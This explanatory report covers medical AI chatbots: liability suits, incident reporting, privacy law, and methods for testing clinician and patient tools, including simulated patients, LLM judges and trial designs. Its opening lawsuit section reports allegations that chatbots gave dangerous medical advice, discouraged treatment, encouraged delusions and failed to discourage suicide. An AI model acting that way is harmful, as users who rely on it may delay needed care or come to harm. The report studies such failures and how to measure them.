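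Proving that the advice caused the harm may be just as difficult. The Florida man who alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment for a blood clot would need to show that the answer was bad, that he would otherwise have gone for care, and that earlier treatment would have made a difference. He couldn't prove the second point from the conversation log alone, because it records only what he and the chatbot wrote.

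States have brought broader claims. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general did so on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. More than a dozen private suits allege other harms.

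OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. That reply mainly addresses the claims about children. No court has yet decided whether the allegations about medical advice are true or whether OpenAI is liable. A consumer protection claim may be easier to prove than an individual injury claim, because a state can focus on what the company told the public about safety and may not have to reconstruct one patient's decisions.

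A new EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person will not have to prove that the maker was careless, and a court may presume a defect when the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove. The directive does not treat information as a product, so companies may still argue that a wrong answer is bad information rather than a software defect. In the UK, it is uncertain whether the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers software supplied without a physical product.

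### Reporting harm

Regulators can act on a pattern of failures only if someone reports them. In the US, the maker of a regulated device generally has 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker. In the EU, makers have 15 days to report most serious incidents and ten days to report a death. Great Britain introduced similar deadlines in June 2025.

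These duties often don't apply to chatbots. The rules don't cover a chatbot that isn't a device, and the FDA's wellness policy lists incident reporting among the requirements the agency does not intend to enforce. Patients can report problems voluntarily through the FDA's MedWatch program or Britain's Yellow Card scheme. But a patient who stayed home on a chatbot's advice and later had a heart attack may never link the heart attack to the advice, and the doctors who treat her may not know that she asked a chatbot.

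The AMA has urged Congress to require chatbot developers to monitor safety after release and report what they find. Such a rule would help most if it also covered harm from missed care. Companies could look for conversations in which a user returns to say she was hospitalized, although this would miss users who never return. Emergency departments could also ask patients whether they had consulted a chatbot, as they do about medicines.

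### Privacy of records

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main federal privacy protection for medical records, covers health care providers, insurers and the companies that handle records on their behalf. A hospital can give patient records to an AI vendor under a contract that binds the vendor to HIPAA's rules. If a patient downloads the same record and uploads it to a consumer chatbot, HIPAA normally no longer applies to that copy.

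Other laws offer some protection. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, and its Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps not covered by HIPAA to tell users about unauthorized disclosures. In 2023, the drug discount company GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million after the FTC alleged that it had shared health information with advertisers without telling users. Washington State goes further by requiring consent for many uses of consumer health data and allowing people to sue.

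The protection of users' data therefore depends largely on the company's own terms. OpenAI says that it stores ChatGPT Health conversations separately and does not use them to train its main models. Those terms do not prevent every disclosure. In 2025 a US court handling a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, so chats that users deleted were not necessarily erased.

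In the EU, health data keeps its special status under the General Data Protection Regulation when a patient gives it to a chatbot. The regulation applies to the company running the chatbot as well as to the hospital, and the company generally needs the patient's explicit consent or another specific legal ground to use the data. A patient who uploads her mother's test results may also be sharing information that her mother never agreed to disclose.

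## How each kind of tool should be tested

The law seldom requires a chatbot's maker to show that it helps patients, so most of the evidence comes from tests that researchers chose to run. Those tests fall into five levels, from the software by itself to the patient's health:

1. **The model alone.** Researchers give the software set questions or cases and score its output.
2. **Simulated conversations.** A program or an actor plays the user.
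3. **Real users on set cases.** Clinicians or laypeople work through written cases with the tool.
4. **Ordinary use.** Researchers record what people do with the tool in a clinic or at home.
5. **Health outcomes.** Researchers measure whether patients end up healthier than similar patients without the tool.

### What each level can establish

Testing the model alone is more informative for a clinician's tool than for a patient's tool. A sepsis model takes its input from the medical record, so a hospital can run it on current patients while hiding the output from staff, then compare its alarms with what happened. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) places this "silent" or "shadow" evaluation before the first use in real care. Silent evaluation shows how often the alarms would be right but not how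 staff would respond to them.

A patient's tool has no input until the patient types something, so researchers have to make up the wording of the test questions. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* put 61 such questions to five chatbots and found unsafe or potentially misleading content in answers from all five. The paper warns that these results do not show whether users would understand the answers or whether the chatbots are safe in real use.

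Simulated conversations can show whether a chatbot asks for a missing fact and whether its advice changes once the user provides it. This testing matters most for patients' tools, but it also applies to an LLM that a doctor questions about a case. Simulations are good at finding failures, but they are a poor guide to how common those failures will be in real use.

Testing real users on prepared cases can show whether they decide better with the tool than without it. Researchers can also plant errors in the advice without hurting patients. But a written case gives clinicians facts they would normally have to gather, and laypeople acting out an illness are not frightened or in pain.

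Only a study of ordinary use can show whether people open the tool and what they do next. The medical record usually shows how clinicians responded. To learn how patients responded, researchers have to follow people who may never contact a clinic, or recruit patients who already have an appointment.

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) took the second approach in a randomized trial covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits to a Chinese hospital. Half of the participating doctors' patients could use a chatbot before their visit. In the conversation logs, the chatbot added cautions 87.6% of the times it mentioned antibiotics, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time.

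Care shifted in the same direction. The share of patients who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share who had tests rose by 2.7 points from 23%. Patients offered the chatbot were less satisfied and less inclined to follow medical advice, although some of these survey estimates were imprecise. Their doctors found them less compliant but easier to communicate with. Testing only the chatbot's factual accuracy would not have detected these effects.

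Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, so the effect on actual users was probably larger. Researchers estimate it by dividing the effect of the offer by the share who took it up:

effect on users = effect of the offer ÷ share who used the tool

For prescriptions, the result is 4.6 ÷ 0.17, or about 27 points. This estimate assumes that the offer had no effect on people who ignored it, and applies only to patients who would accept such an offer. A hospital deciding whether to offer the chatbot to everyone needs the 4.6-point figure.

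The trial provides much less evidence about health. Patients offered the chatbot were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but the result was only marginally significant, and some patients may have gone elsewhere for care. Chen and colleagues also can't say how many of the missing prescriptions were needed.

Health outcomes are the most important evidence and the hardest to get, because serious harm is rare. Even the Nairobi trial of AI Consult was far too small to detect a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions. A tool that suggests questions for an appointment should not need such a trial, but one that tells people with chest pain whether to stay home needs at least a large study of what its users do. The FDA's proposed competency assessment would also require more evidence for riskier products.

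### Measures and formulas

The two kinds of tool need different measures because a clinician's tool can be judged partly by its output, while a patient's tool succeeds only if the patient acts well.

| Question | Clinician's tool | Patient's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Are dangerous cases caught? | Sensitivity = true alarms ÷ all patients with the condition | Timely care = users who got urgent care in time ÷ all users who needed it |
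| How much effort is wasted? | False alarm rate = false alarms ÷ all patients without the condition | Needless care = users who sought urgent care without needing it ÷ all users who did not need it |
| Does the output mean what it seems to mean? | Calibration = observed events ÷ predicted events, at each level of risk | Understanding = users who can say what to do, how soon and what would change the plan ÷ all users |
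| Do users respond well to the advice? | Wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice, and right advice rejected ÷ all right advice | Appropriate action = users who took an acceptable action ÷ all users |
| Does the choice suit the patient? | Seldom measured, since the clinician is expected to ask | Fit with values = informed users whose choice matches what matters most to them ÷ all users |
| Does the tool make a difference? | Result for clinicians with the tool − result for clinicians without it, including patient outcomes | Result for people offered the tool − result for people not offered it, including health |
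| Whom does it fail? | Each measure by patient group and by the clinician's experience | Each measure by language, literacy, age and income |

To judge how far to trust an alarm, a doctor needs to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are true. Sensitivity and the false alarm rate aren't enough. The positive predictive value of the Epic Sepsis Model was only 12%. The value falls as the condition becomes rarer, even if the model stays the same.

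A tool can rank patients correctly, as the HEART score does, and still be poorly calibrated. If a program applied the original study's 20.3% risk to 1,000 moderate-score patients like those in the large US study, it would predict 203 events, but about ten would occur. The ratio of observed to predicted events would be 0.05, when it should be close to 1. Researchers also use the Brier score, which is the average of (predicted probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

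Evaluators should always split an override rate into good overrides, which reject wrong advice, and bad ones, which reject right advice. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, clinicians overrode about 34% of the advice overall. They would have had the same rate if they had rejected a third of the advice at random, but they actually rejected wrong advice three times as often as right advice.

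When testing a tool for patients, it is most important to include every user in the denominator, even those who gave up halfway. Otherwise, a confusing tool will look good because only its most capable users reach the end. To measure understanding, researchers can ask users to explain the advice in their own words, which reveals more than asking whether it was clear. To measure whether care was timely, they also need to set a deadline for each condition, since a day's delay matters far more for a stroke than for a rash.

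The measure of whether a choice fits the patient's values comes from research on decision aids. *Availability and effectiveness of decision aids for supporting shared decision making* lists seven signs that an aid works, including a better match between the chosen option and the features that matter most to an informed patient. Researchers can ask patients to rank what matters to them before they choose, then compare the choice with the ranking. This measure isn't useful when only one action is safe.

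Averages can hide a group that a tool serves badly. If 90% of fluent readers act appropriately but only 65% of poor readers do, and poor readers make up a fifth of users, the overall figure is a respectable 85%.

### A doctor, a search engine or no help

The obvious comparison for a clinician's tool is the same kind of clinician using the software she already has. People disagree about what a patient's tool should be compared with, and the choice can determine the result of the test.

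Some people hold a health chatbot to a doctor's standard because it gives personal advice on the same questions, and patients may rely on that advice instead of seeing a doctor. A company that presents its chatbot as a replacement for a consultation should have to meet that standard. Others compare the chatbot with a web search or no help at all, since many users would otherwise have had nothing better. They can fairly object that withholding a useful tool because it is worse than a doctor doesn't help people who can't see one. But a mediocre chatbot could pass this easier test and then attract people who would otherwise have called a doctor.

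The same tool can fail a test when compared with a doctor and pass when compared with a search engine. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 people need urgent care. If they all phoned a doctor, 92 would get it in time, compared with 80 if they all used a chatbot and 70 if they all used a search engine.

Neither result settles whether releasing the chatbot would help, because some of its users would otherwise have phoned a doctor and others would have searched. If 30 of the 100 would have phoned a doctor and 70 would have searched, about 77 would have got timely care without the chatbot (0.3 × 92 + 0.7 × 70), so the chatbot's 80 is an improvement. If 60 would have phoned a doctor, about 83 would have got timely care without the chatbot, so it does harm. With these numbers, the chatbot helps only if fewer than about 45% of its users would otherwise have phoned a doctor.

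The best comparator for deciding whether to release a tool is whatever its intended users would do without it. Comparing the tool with no help is rarely realistic and favors the tool. A trial can instead let the control group use any source, as Bean and colleagues did. Before assigning participants to a group, researchers should also ask what they would normally do. The same chatbot may help uninsured people at night and harm people with a free nurse line, and an average over both would conceal the harm.

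### Simulated patients and AI judges

Human testers are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly have one LLM play the patient and another score the answers. SAFE-Triage, a November 2026 framework for emergency triage tools that patients use, combines simulated patients and LLM scoring with human review. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) applies it to two tools. One used GPT-5.2 for all the triage. The other used a statistical model to set the urgency after a series of yes-or-no questions, and an LLM to write most of the text.

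The GPT-5.2 tool and the rule-based tool were both tested on the records of 10,030 emergency visits that triage nurses had rated on the five-level Emergency Severity Index. The GPT-5.2 tool matched the nurse's rating in 57.5% of cases and under-triaged 13.1%. The rule-based tool matched it in 42.8% and under-triaged 29.8%.

The rule-based tool did better on other tests. It gave the same urgency level every time the researchers repeated a case, while the GPT-5.2 tool gave its most common answer in 85% of runs on average. The rule-based tool's text was also shorter and scored better on a standard readability formula. A buyer who checked only consistency and readability would have chosen the tool that under-triaged more than twice as often. Clinicians rated the GPT-5.2 tool's text as clearer, so the formula was a poor guide even to clarity.

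These accuracy figures do not show how the tools would perform for people at home. Every patient in the records was admitted to the hospital, and only 43 were in the two least urgent levels, so the test cannot establish whether either tool recognizes someone who could safely stay home. The nurses had vital signs that the tools lacked, which may explain some of the disagreement between them. But the researchers had fitted the rule-based tool's statistical model to the same visits, so that tool's results are probably too favorable.

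#### How well AI judges agree with people

Two critical care clinicians and an AI judge, also GPT-5.2, scored both tools' output on 40 cases. The judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.19 with the clinicians' scores, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship. The actual agreement may be even lower, because the average ignores minus signs and so counts some disagreement as agreement. But the clinicians gave the GPT-5.2 tool an average of 5.75 out of 6, and when nearly every score is high, even a good judge's scores will correlate weakly with them.

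Giving the judge answers written by clinicians brought its ratings closer to the clinicians' on some questions. For the rule-based tool, the judge's correlation with the clinicians rose from 0.31 to 0.73 on whether the triage advice was appropriate, but fell from 0.48 to 0.39 on diagnosis. The paper's discussion nevertheless lists diagnosis among the improvements. Clinicians need to write these answers only once per case, so developers could reuse them to test each new version.

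The judge was more useful for comparing the tools. It preferred the GPT-5.2 tool overall, as the clinicians did. LLM judges may overrate their own output, which *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) says can distort comparisons even when overall agreement looks high. But a judge from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also preferred the GPT-5.2 tool in 38 of 40 cases. The clinicians knew which tool they were rating, so their preference does not fully confirm the judges' results.

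Neither the judge's scores nor the clinicians' could replace ratings from patients. Two graduate students without clinical training rated how well the tools communicated, and their scores had almost no correlation with the clinicians' (0.13 for one tool and −0.12 for the other) or with the judge's. The students were young and healthy, so they may not represent patients well either. In Google's trial of visit preparation, patients and clinicians also rated the same conversations differently.

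Reviews of AI judges are more encouraging, but the results depend on the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) covers 134 studies and finds moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documents but 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. Doctors often disagree about such reasoning too. In one benchmark, a panel of AI judges agreed with clinicians slightly more (0.47) than clinicians agreed with each other (0.43).

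A more serious problem is that a judge and a tool may have the same gaps in their training. If both were trained on text that rarely mentions a certain drug interaction, the tool will omit it and the judge will give full marks. Of the 49 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, 27 used only GPT models as judges, and 13 involved no human experts. Developers should check a judge against clinicians separately for each quality it scores. *AI Consilium* cites a comparison in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria.

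#### How well simulated patients imitate real ones

The simulated patient in SAFE-Triage was unusually easy to interview. With the GPT-5.2 tool, its typical reply was 13 words long, and it expressed uncertainty in 0.8% of replies. With the rule-based tool, it answered "no" about any symptom missing from the record. The woman with the tight chest might have said she was short of breath "only on the stairs," but the simulated patient would have denied the symptom if nobody had recorded it.

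Simulated patients can also look realistic on average but be wrong in detail. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients with real people who had the same total scores on questionnaires, including the PHQ-9, a nine-item measure of depression. Their answers to individual questions differed, because each simulated answer tended to match the severity implied by the instructions. A real person may sleep badly but have a normal appetite, so tests of a chatbot need to include such uneven cases.

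The best way to check AI patients would be to compare them with real patients in conversation, but privacy rules make records of those conversations hard to obtain. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) therefore compares AI patients with actors who play patients for medical students. This is a weaker test, because an AI that sounds like an actor may not sound like a real patient. In Bean's experiment, simulated users did much better than human ones.

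Simulation is still useful early in testing. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026), which evaluates an antidepressant decision aid, describes simulation as a way to run controlled tests at scale without human trials. If a tool misses a heart attack in a plausible simulated conversation, the developer has found a real fault. But a tool that passes a thousand such conversations may still fail with people who leave out information.

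### Frameworks and reporting guidelines

Several frameworks can help evaluators decide what to measure or report. In 2025 Dullabh and colleagues drew on 147 sources to build one for patient-centered decision support. It has six domains: safe, timely, effective, efficient, equitable and patient-centered. These contain 34 narrower subjects, which evaluators can measure for individuals, populations, organizations or computer systems.

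One of their examples is a stroke risk calculator that helps people over 75 with atrial fibrillation decide whether to take a blood thinner. An evaluator might count strokes and bleeding, check that patients saw the estimate before starting treatment, compare results by sex and race, and measure how much patients took part in the decision. The framework is a good way to avoid measuring only accuracy. But it sets no passing scores, specifies no comparator, and leaves the evaluator to decide what to do when a tool improves speed but worsens safety. Dullabh and colleagues acknowledge that the framework needs testing and that its equity and patient-centered domains are among the less developed.

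The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) are older and stricter. According to *Ten years of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration*, they began in 2003, when hundreds of decision aids were in use or in development and people had trouble telling which were reliable. The version described in *Decision aids for thrombolytic therapy in acute ischemic stroke* has 44 criteria. Six define what counts as a decision aid, ten guard against harmful bias, and 28 concern quality.

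These standards suit tools with fixed content, such as a leaflet, which an assessor can read in full. They are harder to apply to a chatbot, which writes a new answer for each patient. *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration* also notes that decision aids are meant to accompany counseling, which a chatbot user may not have. The standards are still useful for checking whether a chatbot's answer about treatment covers every option, with its benefits and harms.

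Three other guidelines list what researchers should report, each for a different type of study. CHART is for studies in which researchers question a chatbot and score its answers. *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists its 39 sub-items, including the exact model version, the date of each query, the full prompts, the reference answer and whether raters knew which chatbot they were scoring. Fewer than 40% of 137 earlier studies had reported key details such as the query date. CHART does not cover randomized trials or studies that follow patients over time, so it applies mainly to the first two levels of evidence.

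DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline by Vasey and colleagues, is for small, early studies in real care. Researchers following it report how they trained users, how often users disagreed with the software and why, what errors occurred, and any changes to the software during the study. A comparison group is optional because such studies are usually too small to show that a tool works. The guideline leaves out costs, users' trust and users' ability to interpret the output. Vasey and colleagues considered trust important but knew of no accepted way to measure it. Leaving it out matters more for patients' tools, because a patient who trusts a wrong answer may have no one to correct her, as a colleague might correct a clinician.

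*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presents CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the standard guideline for reporting randomized trials. The items require researchers to name the intended users and the algorithm version, explain how they handled poor input, and describe how the output contributed to decisions. None covers whether patients understood the output or whether the result still holds after an update. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* found that 65 trials reported a median of 90% of the recommended items but often omitted the algorithm version. Without the version, a reader can't tell which product a trial tested.

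Complete reporting does not make a study sound. A researcher could follow CHART perfectly while testing a chatbot on ten easy questions.

### One interaction checker, two test plans

Suppose a company builds a drug-interaction checker and sells it to pharmacies, then offers it to the public as an app. Both versions use the same database, and an LLM writes the explanations. The plans below use invented figures, which a real team would replace with results from a pilot study.

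| | For pharmacists | For patients |
|---|---|---|
| Main outcome | Serious interactions still unresolved when the patient leaves | Appropriate action within 48 hours by people with an interaction, and needed medicines stopped by people without one |
| Other outcomes | Good and bad overrides, alerts per 100 prescriptions, time per prescription, hospital admissions | Understanding, calls to pharmacists, delays in starting treatment, differences between groups |
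| Comparator | The pharmacy's current software | Whatever people normally use, including a call to a pharmacist |
| Sample | 64 pharmacies and 1,280 patients with a serious interaction | 8,825 people, plus extra participants who read poorly or speak another language |
| Stopping rule | One review halfway, for benefit or harm | A review after every 1,000 people, for harm only |
| After an update | Known dangerous pairs, then alert and override rates | The same pairs in patients' own words, then a test with 200 users |

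#### The pharmacists' plan

The trial should assign whole pharmacies at random, because a pharmacist who learned about an interaction from the new checker would remember it when serving a patient in the control group. An expert panel would review dispensing records from both groups, without knowing which software each pharmacy used, and decide which interactions were serious. It would also alert the pharmacy to any that were still dangerous.

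Suppose 20% of serious interactions now go unresolved and the company hopes to reduce this to 12%. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two shares, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

That gives 326 patients per group. But patients at one pharmacy tend to have similar results because the same few people serve them, so each adds less information than a patient from another pharmacy would. To correct for this, the sample size is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of patients per pharmacy and the ICC measures how similar results are within a pharmacy. With 20 patients per pharmacy and an ICC of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so the trial needs 636 patients, or 32 pharmacies, in each group. If one customer in 100 has a serious interaction, the 64 pharmacies would have to screen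 about 128,000 people in total.

An independent board would look at the results once, halfway through. It would stop the trial for benefit only if the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large by chance, was below 0.005. The limit must be this strict because an early benefit often shrinks. The board could stop the trial for harm on weaker evidence. Both groups would keep their existing alerts for the most dangerous pairs. A serious injury linked to the checker would pause the trial immediately.

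#### The patients' plan

The app would mostly help with drug interactions that pharmacists can't see. If a woman takes a blood thinner and buys ibuprofen at a supermarket, the pharmacy's software has no record of the ibuprofen, and the combination can cause serious bleeding. She should avoid the ibuprofen and ask a pharmacist about another painkiller. A badly worded warning might lead her to stop the blood thinner instead, which could cause a stroke.

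The trial therefore needs two main outcomes, one for people who have an interaction and one for people who don't. A checker that warned everyone about everything might do well in the first group, but it would frighten people in the second into stopping medicines they need. The app should pass only if it improves the first group's outcome without appreciably worsening the second's.

Researchers could recruit people who take several medicines, including some bought without a prescription, and assign them individually. Individual assignment is less risky here than it would be with pharmacists, because Chen and colleagues found no sign that giving some patients access to a chatbot changed the care of others. A study pharmacist would check every participant's list of medicines and phone immediately about the most dangerous combinations, whichever group the person was in. The pharmacist would phone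 about the rest after 48 hours, once researchers had recorded what people did. The app's advice on the most dangerous combinations would need a separate test with written cases.

If 60% of people with an interaction now act appropriately and the app could raise this to 70%, the formula gives 353 people with an interaction per group. If one participant in ten has an interaction, the trial needs 3,530 participants per group. Allowing for a fifth to drop out brings the total to 8,825 across both groups. This would include enough people without an interaction to rule out a rise of more than two percentage points in the share who stop a medicine, assuming that about 5% stop one anyway.

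The sample would still be too small to show whether the app works for people who read poorly. If they made up a quarter of participants, each group would contain only about 88 of them with an interaction, and the estimated benefit would have a margin of error of 14 points either way. The plan therefore recruits extra people who read poorly. The board would not stop the trial early for benefit, because it would then be unclear whether the app works for them. It would stop the trial if clearly more app users than control participants had taken a harmful combination or abandoned a needed medicine. The threshold for this decision would account for the board's repeated reviews of the data.

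#### After the model changes

Both trials should keep the software fixed, but the company will want to update it afterward. Dullabh and colleagues (2026) call for independent testing and for periodic checks that performance has not drifted. For this checker, the company could rerun 300 known dangerous pairs before every release and block any version that missed one. Even if a version missed none, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, since the upper limit after n cases without a failure is about 3 ÷ n.

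In pharmacies, the company could then watch for sudden changes in the number of alerts and overrides, and restore the old version if either looked wrong. It has no such data from people at home. An update might also keep every fact correct but change "ask your pharmacist before taking ibuprofen" into a longer sentence that fewer people understand. So the company should enter the 300 pairs as patients would, with brand names and spelling mistakes, and have 200 users explain the advice in their own words. If 85% understood the old version, a test of this size would reliably detect a fall to 75% but would miss a fall to 80% about half the time.

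An AI judge could score the explanations more cheaply, as long as the judge's version stayed fixed. Li and colleagues reviewed 49 studies, and none had tested whether a judge's scores remained stable over time. If the company gets the LLM from an outside supplier, it should also run a short set of cases every day, since the supplier may change the model without announcing it.
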